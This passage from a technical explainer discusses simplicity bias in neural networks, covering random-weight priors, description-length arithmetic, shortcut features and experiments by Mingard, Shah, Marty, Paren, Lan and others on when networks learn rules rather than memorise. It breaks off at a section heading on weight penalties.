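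The bound has several limits.

- It sets a maximum probability but no minimum, so a simple function can still be rare.
- It does not prove that a network has any bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues state that if there is a bias, it will follow this form.
- It applies to one function at a time and does not say whether simple functions as a group are likely.
- It says nothing about whether the simple function is the correct one.

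A low complexity score does not guarantee that a network will find a function easily. One example is the function of five bits that outputs 1 when the last two bits match, which is the exact opposite of the second candidate in the four-example puzzle. Its output string is 1001 repeated eight times, so its Lempel-Ziv complexity is low, but when Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random networks, none of them computed it. When they trained such networks on 16 of the 32 inputs, the networks did not generalise well on this function. They did better on 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the fourth bit.

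### Why a weak bias is not enough

A random network can be about 1,000 times more likely to compute a particular function with 10 bits of complexity than a particular one with 20 bits. But there are about 1,000 times more functions with 20 bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. If the bias is at full strength (a = 1), the two effects cancel, and the network is as likely to compute one of the 20-bit functions as one of the 10-bit functions. If the bias is weaker, the network is more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one.

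| Strength of the bias (a) | One 10-bit function compared with one 20-bit function | All 20-bit functions compared with all 10-bit functions | All 120-bit functions compared with all 10-bit functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 times likelier | Equally likely | Equally likely |
| 0.9 | 512 times likelier | 2 times likelier | 2,048 times likelier |
| 0.5 | 32 times likelier | 32 times likelier | About 4 × 10¹⁶ times likelier |
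| 0 | Equally likely | 1,024 times likelier | About 10³³ times likelier |

Training data rule out most of these functions. Suppose a network is trained on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, and the intended rule has a complexity of 30 bits. Suppose also that training picks among the perfect fits in proportion to their prior probability, as some experiments with gradient descent suggest it roughly does. A function chosen without regard to the examples fits all 64 with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so about 2⁶⁴ of the roughly 2¹²⁸ most complex functions fit.

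At full strength, the rule has a weight of 2⁻³⁰ and the lucky fits of every complexity add up to about 2⁻⁵⁷, so the rule is over 100 million times more likely than all of them combined. At half strength, the rule has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵. Each of the 2⁶⁴ lucky fits among the most complex functions has a weight of 2⁻⁶⁴, so together they have a weight of 1, about 33,000 times that of the rule.

In this calculation, the rule and the lucky fits balance at a bias strength of about 0.68. For a 50-bit rule the balance is at about 0.87, so a more complex rule needs a stronger bias. The lucky fits outweigh a 60-bit rule by about 8 to 1 even at full strength, so the network would need more than 64 examples to find it. The calculation leaves out functions that differ from the rule on only a few inputs, which are a more common source of errors when the bias is strong.

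A simplicity bias can also be too strong. If a is well above 1, complex functions become so rare that a network has difficulty finding them even when the data require them.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

In early studies, networks with a bias towards simple functions generalised well, but some other property of the networks could have been responsible, and researchers had no good way to change the bias to check. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

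They used fully connected networks with seven inputs and 10 layers of 40 units. Instead of ReLU, the units applied tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In tanh networks, the spread of the starting weights changes the simplicity bias. If a unit multiplies signals of 0.1 and −0.1 by 1 and applies tanh, they stay about 0.2 apart. If it multiplies them by 8, they end up about 1.33 apart. Over many layers, large weights amplify small differences until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. In the extreme case of infinitely deep and wide networks with infinitely large weights, each output is an independent coin toss and every function is equally likely.

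Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million sets of weights for each of several spreads. With a spread of 1, the prior was close to that of a ReLU network, and the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as in the first row of the table above. With a spread of 8, almost all draws gave complex functions. The simplest functions were still each about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function, but the average function has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest would come up about three times in 10¹⁴ draws.

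For each target function, they then picked 64 of the 128 inputs at random, trained a network until it fitted all of them, and measured its errors on the other 64. They repeated this 1,000 times per target, with new starting weights each time. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner that picks at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data.

| Learner | Error on simple targets | Error on very complex targets | Function it finds most often |
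|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a starting spread of 1 | Lowest of the three | High | Usually simpler than the target |
| Network with a starting spread of 8 | Much higher | High | Usually more complex than the target |
| Unbiased learner | About half wrong | About half wrong | No favourite |

The two networks fitted their training data equally well and could represent the same functions. In another test, with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the functions learned by the network with a spread of 1 all had a Lempel-Ziv complexity of about 70 or less, while those learned by the network with a spread of 8 all had a complexity of about 70 or more.

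Mingard and colleagues also discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. For the unbiased learner, the error grew steadily as they raised the limit, because this let in more wrong functions that fitted the data. For the network with a spread of 1, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference, because the network hardly ever produced functions that complex.

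ReLU networks are a useful control because their prior barely changes with the spread of the starting weights. Mingard and colleagues report that their results after training did not change much either when the loss was cross-entropy, which keeps falling as outputs of the correct sign grow. With squared error, which is lowest when outputs are exactly 1 or −1, large starting weights made ReLU networks generalise worse although the prior was the same. The prior therefore explains much of the difference between networks, but not all of it.

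### Do the results hold for larger networks?

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called a network with seven yes-or-no inputs "extremely unrealistic" and said the title should claim only what the experiment covers. Mingard and colleagues replied that the small network is a deliberate simplification, and that it can represent all 2¹²⁸ functions and easily overfit. They also got very similar results from calculations for infinitely wide networks. A second referee supported the choice of a small, controllable problem.

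In larger experiments, on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR10 photographs, fully connected tanh networks made more test errors when they were deeper or started with larger weights, both of which weaken the simplicity bias. Scrambling 25% or 50% of the digit labels, which makes the task more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased networks, as had happened with complex seven-bit functions.

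They could not list every possible picture, so they measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of pictures that the network classifies differently after a small change to the pixels. They also could not calculate how well each possible function fits the data. The picture experiments are consistent with the explanation, but these limits make them a less direct test than the seven-bit experiments.

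### Logical formulas and the size of the weights

Unlike Lempel-Ziv complexity, formula length has a clear connection to the inside of a network. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studied simplified networks with discrete weights and proved that they correspond one-to-one with formulas made of "and" clauses joined by "or". The length of the shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute it.

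A small example shows why such a link might exist. We can build a network with one hidden unit for each "and" clause and a weight of 1 or −1 for each input the clause mentions. The output unit computes whether any clause is true.

- Copying the first bit takes one hidden unit and one non-zero weight.
- Comparing the last two bits takes two hidden units and four non-zero weights.
- The stored list, "(a and c and not b) or (a and b and not c)", takes two hidden units and six non-zero weights.

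In these networks, the prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas. Weight decay strengthens this preference, because penalising large weights then also penalises long formulas. Mingard found that weight decay significantly improved generalisation. The one-to-one match holds for the simplified model, but ordinary networks with continuous weights need not follow it exactly.

The worst case by this measure is parity, which is true when the number of 1s in the input is odd. For seven bits, its shortest formula of this kind has 64 clauses, each containing all seven inputs. Parity is hard for networks to learn. On five-bit inputs with 16 examples, a network with a spread of 1 did worse than random guessing. A similar network learned parity well from 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, probably in part because only 28 were left out.

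### Frequency and the choice of activation function

For functions of continuous numbers, a common measure of simplicity is frequency, or how quickly the output goes up and down as the input changes. The activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, strongly affects which frequencies a network can easily produce. With one input, a layer of ReLU units can bend its output at most once per unit, so a function that goes up and down many times needs many units. A single sine unit, sin(αx), can go up and down as fast as we like if we increase its weight α.

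Teney and colleagues have argued that the simplicity bias comes from the ReLU activation function. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues' summary of two of the Teney papers, *Neural redshift* (2024) and *Do we always need the simplicity bias?* (2025), ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. For those tasks, an activation function that makes complex functions more likely can work better.

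In experiments, tanh networks whose starting weights had a spread of 1 had almost the same prior as ReLU networks, so ReLU cannot be the only source of the bias towards simple functions. However, tanh networks lose this bias when their starting weights are large, while ReLU networks keep it for starting weights of any size.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language. A string's Kolmogorov complexities in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, because a translator program can convert one language into the other. This difference is negligible for very long strings, but for a function with 128 possible inputs, the translator may be longer than the whole list of outputs.

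In the four-example puzzle, the preference for copying the first bit came from the way we wrote down the inputs. We can call the three bits a, b and c, and replace b with a new bit d, which is 1 when b and c differ. The four examples, written as a, d and c, become 000 → 0, 001 → 0, 111 → 1 and 110 → 1. The rule "output 1 if the last two bits differ" is now "copy d", which is as short as "copy a". A fully connected network that starts from random weights treats all input positions alike, so nothing in its design favours either rule.

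Mingard and colleagues reply that an unusual ordering of the inputs takes bits to describe, so a full description has to include it. They also found the same overall difference between the two tanh networks with three different measures of complexity. More fundamentally, researchers can measure the prior without choosing a language, by counting how often each function comes up. The architecture and the format of the inputs then act as the language. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the related criticism that the choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias and needs its own justification.

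### Why should the data be simple?

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a preference for simplicity cannot improve a learner's average accuracy over all possible target functions. As in the four-example puzzle, the learner still gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average.

However, the extra error that this preference causes on other functions is hard to notice. Only about 2³¹ of the 2¹²⁸ seven-bit functions, a share of about 6 × 10⁻³⁰, have a complexity of 30 bits or less. A learner that made no errors on these could compensate with an average error on the rest that is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ above one half. The poor result on five-bit parity is an example of this compensation.

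A preference for simplicity helps if the functions people want to learn are simpler than a typical function. Mingard and colleagues present this as a condition of their explanation, which relies on structured data as well as on the bias. They cite estimates that handwritten digits vary in about 15 independent ways, although each picture has 784 pixels, and that CIFAR10 photographs vary in about 35, although each has 3,072 colour values. These figures describe the inputs, so they suggest but do not prove that the labels also follow a simple pattern.

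### Is there a proof that simpler functions generalise better?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind have a gap. Classical learning theory has theorems that link simplicity to generalisation, but in them simplicity is a property of the whole set of functions a learner can choose from. If the set is small, a function in it is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, however complicated the functions are. A set of 1,000 functions picked at random from the 2¹²⁸ has the same guarantee as a set of 1,000 very simple ones.

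The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that the network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to good generalisation. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a familiar methodological rule.

The nearest thing to such a theorem is a bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. It applies to a learner that picks among the perfect fits in proportion to their prior probability. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights fits all m training examples. For a share 1 − δ of all possible training sets, the expected error ε satisfies

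−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

With 64 examples and δ = 0.01, the results are as follows.

| Probability of fitting the examples with random weights | Maximum expected error |
|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 23% |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 38% |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ (all functions equally likely) | 57%, worse than guessing |

The bound is tighter when the prior matches the data well, and it contains no term for simplicity. If a network's prior favoured a family of very complicated functions, and the data came from that family, the guarantee would be just as good. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly object that bounds of this type are useful only when the prior happens to suit the data.

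The two sides disagree less than it seems. The experiments show that networks have a measurable bias, that weakening it hurts performance on simple targets, and that it helps little on complex ones. They do not explain why pictures, speech or text should be simple in the sense that suits a network. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible answers. The world may be simple, but they find this too broad to explain much. People may also create simple patterns when they select, label and organise data. Or the assumption may hold only in particular fields. For photographs, for example, Batterman and Woodward (2025) point to statistical regularities in how pixels relate to one another at different scales, which deep networks are well suited to find. It is not clear whether a preference for such regularities still counts as a preference for simplicity.

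## How many examples does it take before a rule beats a list?

With only a few examples, a preference for short descriptions can favour the list, because writing down the labels can take less space than stating any rule that produces them. Two-part description length makes the comparison exact by adding the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to state the labels once the model is known, and selecting the model with the smallest total.

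### Counting the bits

If a model gives the correct label probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits to encode. A label with probability 1 takes 0 bits, and a label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit. Suppose "yes" and "no" labels are equally common, and there are three ways to describe them.

- A list uses no model and states every label, at 1 bit each.
- A shortcut takes 5 bits to state and is right 90% of the time. Labels it gets right cost 0.15 bits and exceptions cost 3.32 bits, so the average is 0.47 bits per label.
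- The true rule takes 40 bits to state and is always right, so the labels cost nothing more.

| Examples | List | Shortcut | Rule | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7.3 | 40 | List |
| 9 | 9 | 9.2 | 40 | List |
| 10 | 10 | 9.7 | 40 | Shortcut |
| 74 | 74 | 39.7 | 40 | Shortcut |
| 75 | 75 | 40.2 | 40 | Rule |
| 200 | 200 | 98.8 | 40 | Rule |

The number of examples at which one description becomes shorter than another is the extra bits its model needs divided by the bits it saves on each label. The shortcut needs 5 more bits than the list and saves 0.53 bits per label, so it is shorter after 9.4 examples. The rule needs 35 more bits than the shortcut and saves 0.47 bits per label, so it is shorter after 74.6.

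The next table changes one number at a time. Ties go to the simpler model.

| Change | List is shortest | Shortcut is shortest | Rule is shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 9 | 10 to 74 | From 75 |
| The rule costs 20 bits | Up to 9 | 10 to 31 | From 32 |
| The shortcut is right 80% of the time | Up to 17 | 18 to 48 | From 49 |
| The shortcut is right 70% of the time | Up to 40 | Never | From 41 |
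| The shortcut is right 99% of the time | Up to 5 | 6 to 433 | From 434 |
| The shortcut is always right | Up to 5 | From 6 | Never |

A very reliable shortcut delays the rule far more than a moderately reliable one, and if the shortcut never fails, more data of the same kind doesn't help. The rule needs fewer examples to beat the list when there are more equally common labels. With ten equally common classes, each label takes 3.32 bits, so the 40-bit rule is shorter than the list from 13 examples instead of 41.

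These thresholds are averages. About 35% of ten-example training sets contain no exception to the 90% shortcut, so they give a learner no evidence against it.

### How many bits does a network take?

The 40-bit figure was an assumption, and it is hard to replace with a measurement for a neural network. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units that takes small colour pictures as input has about 850,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take 27 million bits, so a list of 280,000 yes-or-no labels would be far shorter. Rounding the weights saves bits, but as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, the choice of precision then affects the result.

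Prequential coding does not require sending the weights. Alice and Bob have the same untrained network, training recipe and inputs, but only Alice has the labels.

1. Alice sends the first few labels, using the untrained network's predictions as the code.
2. Both train the network on those labels and end up with identical copies.
3. Alice sends the next batch, using the new predictions, and they train again.
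4. After the last batch, Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself.

Suppose the network needs 1 bit per label before training, 0.8 after 10 examples, 0.4 after 20, 0.1 after 40 and none after 80. The successive batches of 10, 10, 20 and 40 labels then take 10, 8, 8 and 4 bits, or 30 in total. Since the final network needs no bits for the labels, all 30 count as the description length of the model. By this measure, a model has a short description if the network learns it from few examples.

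A rule's description length therefore depends on the learner. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) define it for a given starting network and training algorithm. It is shorter for a network that already contains most of the rule than for an untrained one.

The definition also determines whether stored labels count towards the model's description length. Yang and colleagues subtract the number of bits the final network needs to encode its training labels, while Donoway and colleagues subtract the number it would need to encode the same number of new labels. If a network stores 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, the first method gives the model a description length of about 1,000 bits, because the labels are now in the weights. The second gives about zero, because the network has learned nothing that helps with new inputs.

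### Coloured digits with watermarks

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks switch between features at the dataset sizes this arithmetic predicts. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. Each picture belonged to one of two groups and carried three kinds of information.

- The shape of the digit determines the label in the same way in both groups, so it is the rule.
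- The colour depends on the label, but one group uses green for small digits and red for large ones, and the other group does the opposite. Colour alone is a useful shortcut only if one group is larger.
- A watermark in the last column of pixels comes from a bank of random patterns, with a separate bank for each group. A network that memorises the patterns can work out the group, and the colour then gives the label.

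In the first experiment, three quarters of the pictures came from one group and there was no useful watermark. Colour gave the right answer 75% of the time, and shape always did. The prediction was that networks would use colour when they had few examples and shape when they had more.

The second experiment used groups of equal size, so colour alone was useless. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. Colour and watermark together were always right, but using them meant memorising 100 patterns. Here, networks were predicted to use shape at first and abandon it later. Shape is still the rule because the watermarks don't help with pictures from a new group.

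To estimate the description length of each feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the others, so that only one feature could predict the label. They then trained new networks from scratch on larger and larger amounts of this data and added up the excess prediction loss, as in the Alice and Bob scheme. They used each trained network's loss on the original task to estimate the number of bits needed per label. They included partly trained networks as candidates. For example, a network that has learned only the rough geometry of the digits takes fewer bits to describe than one that recognises them well, but it needs more bits per label.

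They separately trained fully connected networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the complete pictures. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test pictures and recorded how much accuracy fell. The observed switch was the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

The networks switched features at close to the dataset sizes the calculation predicted, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed sizes across all the variants. They switched to shape earlier when colours were less reliable, and to watermarks earlier when digit labels were noisier. In the theory, larger watermark banks delay the switch to watermarks because the network has more patterns to memorise. The main difference from the theory was that real networks changed gradually, using both features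 near the switch, while the calculation jumps from one feature to another.

Together, the two kinds of switch define a range of dataset sizes in which the rule is the shortest description:

- lower limit = (cost of rule − cost of shortcut) / (bits per label with shortcut − bits per label with rule)
- upper limit = (cost of complex model − cost of rule) / (bits per label with rule − bits per label with complex model)

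With a rule that is right 85% of the time, encoding each label takes 0.61 bits. If a watermark model that is always right takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the rule, the rule gives the shorter total description only up to about 1,640 examples. In the second experiment, reliance on digit shape did peak at intermediate dataset sizes and then fall. Adding data can therefore make a network less robust, and limiting data can prevent it from learning a complicated feature that works only in the training groups.

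Below this range, the network may use a shortcut or memorise the examples. Marty and colleagues describe memorising as the "rational" solution when there are too few examples to justify the complexity of any structured model. In the worked example above, storing the nine labels gives the shortest description, but it does not help predict the label of a tenth input.

The agreement is good evidence about which feature a network uses when several compete. It is weaker evidence about why a feature is hard to learn, because the measure of difficulty comes from the learning curves of the same type of network. All the tests used one small architecture and features that were easy to separate. Real features overlap, and a network may combine several that are each partly reliable.

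### Networks that use only the simplest feature

The study of this kind of competition goes back to 2020, when Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave networks several features that each predicted the label perfectly. They considered a feature simpler if the boundary between the classes needed fewer straight pieces. The simplest feature had negative examples on one side of zero and positive examples on the other. The complex features, called slabs, alternated between the classes in five or seven bands.

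With one simple feature and 49 slabs, shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's score to 0.50, which is chance. Shuffling all the slabs instead left the score at 1.00. The result was the same with 249 slabs, although networks trained without the simple feature learned the slabs perfectly from the same number of examples.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a test of four standard image networks on joined pictures. One class showed a handwritten 0 above a car, and the other a handwritten 1 above a truck. After training on 50,000 of these pairs, the networks ignored the vehicles completely, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. The paper's longer version reports that the preference for the simplest feature persisted with other optimisers and activation functions, with dropout, and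 with different weight decay settings and sizes of starting weights.

Description length predicts this result. When every feature is always right, the cheapest one gives the shortest description at any dataset size.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder to reconcile with it. They made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of examples, so that it was right 95% of the time, while each seven-band slab was still always right. Networks reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data and relied entirely on the simple feature. They scored 98% to nearly 100% on the training data, so they had also memorised most of the exceptions.

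A code based on the simple feature needs 1 bit for each uninformative example, which comes to 4,000 bits over the 40,000 examples that Shah and colleagues list for their seven-band data. A slab feature has six boundaries instead of one, and the five extra boundaries take only 50 bits at 10 bits each. The slab is therefore a much shorter description, but the networks did not use it.

The result is consistent with the version of the argument in which the number of bits a feature requires depends on the learner. If a network has to see several thousand examples before it makes any progress on a slab, the slab requires several thousand bits, and the simple feature could still require fewer bits in total at 40,000 examples. Shah and colleagues did not measure this number. They tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay without removing the effect, but they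 point out that this does not prove that no setting would remove it.

Later work suggests that networks may learn more about the ignored feature than their outputs show. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the digit-and-vehicle task and reports that networks attend to the vehicles when only the top-ranked components of the trained network are kept.

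### Why gradient descent finds the shortcut first

Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer relies on the simple feature in a simplified version of their data. The simple feature equals the label, which is 1 or −1. The complex feature is 0 for every negative example and either 1 or −1, at random, for every positive one. All the other inputs are noise.

Each example pushes the weight on the simple feature in the same direction, because the feature always has the same sign as the label. The positive examples push the weight on the complex feature up half the time and down half the time, so the pushes nearly cancel. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) bases its proof on this difference between steadily growing and fluctuating gradients. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger by a factor of roughly √d for inputs of d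 numbers, and the weights on the complex feature have barely moved.

That proof concerns data that a single weighted sum can classify. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, gave the first proof for data that a single weighted sum cannot classify. They studied two-layer networks with very small starting weights, trained with an idealised gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps, and divided training into three stages.

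1. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero for every example, so all examples pull with equal strength and the units do not affect one another. Each unit turns towards a direction that best matches the labels. Units that reach one of the best directions grow fastest, and the rest remain negligible.
2. The large units grow to ordinary size without changing direction much. However wide the network is, it behaves like a small one with one unit for each of the best directions.
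3. The network reaches zero loss. For one family of data, it ends up relying on only those directions.

That family resembles the XOR function. For example, the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) can have positive labels, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) negative ones. For a ReLU unit whose weights have direction (v₁, v₂), the match with the labels in the first stage is (|v₁| − |v₂|) / 8. This is 1/8 along the first axis, −1/8 along the second and 0 on the diagonals. The match is therefore strongest, positively or negatively, in the four directions along the axes, and four units are enough to represent them all. With tight clusters around these points, a random network of 16 units covers all four directions about 96% of the time. In a simulation with 4,096 units, almost all lined up in these directions.

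The first two stages hold for general data under mild conditions. The third stage depends on an assumption about how the four-unit network behaves, which Tsoy and Konstantinov support with simulations and partial proofs. Simplicity in this theorem means relying on few directions, which is related to having a short description but not the same.

They also tested a deeper image network on ten classes of pictures, each joining a digit to a photograph below it. During training, the digit always matched the photograph's class. They then used the network's internal features to classify photographs paired with random digits, and accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for the same training recipe on photographs alone. In one version of the test, longer training made the features less useful for photographs, with accuracy falling by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and 256th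 passes through the data.

If the shortcut fails often enough, the exceptions eventually push back. In the XOR model from the first section, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived an idealised case in which the weight on the shortcut stops growing and the weights for XOR grow at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

where λ is the share of examples on which the shortcut fails. At 10% the rate is 0.40, and at 1% it is 0.09. Each training step uses new examples, so a slower rate also means that the network needs more data. This is the same direction as the break-even calculation, where a more reliable shortcut delays the rule. In their simulations, separate groups of units held XOR and the shortcut.

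### Do networks really minimise description length?

Ordinary training reduces the loss on the labels, not the length of the model. Some researchers do train networks on the sum of the two, and *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (2023) applies this approach to networks that store patterns. Weight decay penalises the weight norm instead, which leads to a similar threshold between memorising and generalising.

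A network trained on a parity function can end up far from the shortest description of its data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks to report whether the number of 1s in a hidden half of the input bits was odd. A 16-bit input has 12,870 possible halves, so specifying the right one takes about 14 bits. An ideal compressor would therefore prefer this rule to a list of the labels once there are 14 examples.

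Real networks needed far more examples. A fully connected network and a transformer both learned the 16-bit rule perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. With 2,400 examples of an 18-bit rule, the transformer got 99.3% of the training labels right but only 53.7% of the test labels. It had in effect stored a list of about 2,400 bits when a 16-bit rule would have fit the same data.

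The threshold also depends on the learner. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network could reliably learn rules for up to 22 bits. The transformer, limited to 10,000 training steps, did best with 8,000 examples and could not fit 80,000 examples of the 18-bit rule. Given 100,000 steps, it learned that rule perfectly. Two-part description length has no term for training time, so it cannot predict this failure.

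When the labels were noisy, the order reversed. The fully connected network tended to memorise the wrong labels, while the transformer was more likely to learn the parity rule. Paren warns against treating these results as a direct comparison, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings.

Paren also put two parity rules in the same data. One was right 85% of the time, and the other varied in size and reliability. With 80,000 examples or more, both networks used the better feature in every case, as the description-length argument predicts. In a harder test, five small features were each right 60% of the time and a sixth was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but usually failed to use the sixth feature when it had 10 bits or more.

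Outside these artificial tasks, a model's description length is still related to how well it generalises. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image networks on CIFAR10 with different depths and training settings, and used prequential coding to measure the description length of each. Description length had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with 0.25 for an alternative estimate of how much information the weights hold about the data. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, the correlation was also above 0.9.

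The theorem linking this cost to the description length of the weights requires a condition that fails under strong memorisation, when the trained weights almost completely identify the training labels. Networks that store a very small dataset can easily memorise this strongly, so the theorem gives the least support where the choice between a list and a rule is closest.

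## Can a network be trained to look for the shortest explanation?

Ordinary training does not minimise description length, so some researchers have made minimising it the objective. Their methods have found exact rules from very few examples, but only on small tasks, and they depend heavily on how people choose to encode the solutions.

### Searching for a program that writes the weights

*Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (Schmidhuber, 1997) searches for short computer programs that print a network's weights. *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) reproduces two of the experiments. In both, the network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs their weighted sum. In the first task it has to count the 1s, so every weight must be 1. In the second it has to add up the positions of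 the 1s, so the weights must be 1, 2, 3, ..., 100. Each task has only three training examples.

Gradient descent has great difficulty here, as Piepenbrock and Brugman point out. As in the single-layer copying network, the weights on inputs that are 0 in every example never change, and the weights that do change may be wrong. Suppose an example has 1s at positions 10 and 30, so the answer is 40. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally until each is 20. The network then fits the example perfectly, with two wrong weights and 98 still at zero.

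The search instead runs programs on a simple imaginary computer with 13 instructions. It tries the shortest programs first and stops each one after a fixed time, since some would run for ever. Each time it moves on to longer programs, it doubles the time allowed for the shorter ones. It accepts a program if the weights it prints fit all three examples.

For the counting task, the search found the program 1, 0, 2, 0 after trying nine programs. Instruction 1 prints the number stored at a given address, here 0, as the next weight, and instruction 2 jumps back to address 0. Address 0 holds the program's own first number, 1, so the program prints 1 until all the weights are filled.

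The program for adding positions consists of eight numbers. It reserves a memory cell, adds 1 to it, prints the result as a weight and jumps back to the adding step. The search found it after trying 16,733 programs. Every program accepted in these runs also worked on the test examples. Short programs cannot list the weights one by one, because printing 100 unrelated weights with one instruction each would take about 200 numbers.

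The number of programs the search must run grows quickly with their length. It ran 74 programs to cover every length up to four numbers and 34,341 to cover every length up to eight, an increase of about 4.6 times for each extra number. At that rate, covering programs of up to 20 numbers would take more than 3 trillion runs. Schmidhuber claimed better generalisation only for toy problems where the search is feasible.

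The instruction set also affects the result. When Piepenbrock and Brugman replaced the printing instruction with one that also needs the position of the weight, the shortest solution grew to nine numbers and took 69,349 programs to find. A reimplementation by cybertronai found a three-instruction solution after 58 programs. That version's language runs each program once for every input and supplies the input's position, which already builds in much of the rule. Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, replaced the instructions with frequencies. This gives smoothly varying weights short descriptions, but it helps only if the right weights vary smoothly.

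### Networks that pay for every connection

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) applied the same principle to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information from each step to the next. They minimised the two-part description length directly, so they had to choose a code for writing down a network.

The code for a network begins with the number of units, then describes each unit in turn. A unit's activation function takes no bits if it leaves its input unchanged, 4 bits if it is ReLU and 8 if it is an on-off step. Each connection is encoded as a target unit, a weight and one bit for whether it acts immediately or at the next step. Weights are written as fractions, and each whole number in a fraction takes about twice as many bits as it would in binary. The weight 1 takes 7 bits, 2/5 takes 13 and 0.413,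 or 413/1000, takes 41.

Adding or removing a connection changes the total description length abruptly, so gradient descent alone cannot minimise it. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It repeatedly picks two networks at random, discards the one with the longer total and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of the other. Each run kept a population of 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations, or about 3 billion evaluations.

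Most of the tasks used artificial languages. In the simplest, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. The network predicts the next symbol, and it can predict the end of the string correctly only by counting. For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks by gradient descent, with and without weight penalties, and reported the one that did best on the test data.

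| Task | Shortest description, small training set | Shortest description, larger set | Best standard network, small set | Best standard network, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Equal runs of a, b, c and d | 68.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Runs of a and b that add up to the run of c | 98.9 | 100 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Balanced brackets | 69.9 | 100 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
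| Adding two numbers | 100 | 100 | 74.9 | 79.4 |

The figures are percentages correct on test data. The small training sets had 100 examples and the larger ones had 500, except for addition, where the larger set had 400. For brackets, a step counts as correct only if the network gives every illegal symbol a probability below 0.005.

The gap between 99.8% and 100% matters because the shortest networks were small enough for Lan and colleagues to analyse completely. For six tasks, including the simplest language, brackets and addition, they proved that one of these networks was correct for inputs of any length. The standard networks' predictions were also less exact than one might expect from their accuracy. After training on 500 strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, the best standard network needed 0.51 bits per symbol on test data, while the description-length network needed 0.258, the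 best possible.

With only 100 strings, the description-length method did much worse than a standard network on runs of four letters. This fits the break-even arithmetic, because on a small dataset the bits saved in encoding the data may not offset the bits needed to describe the extra counters. The method can also overfit an unrepresentative sample. When Lan and colleagues selected networks by training score instead of test score, one of the winning networks trained on the larger dataset dropped from 100% to 97.6%.

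### Why weight penalties miss the exact rule

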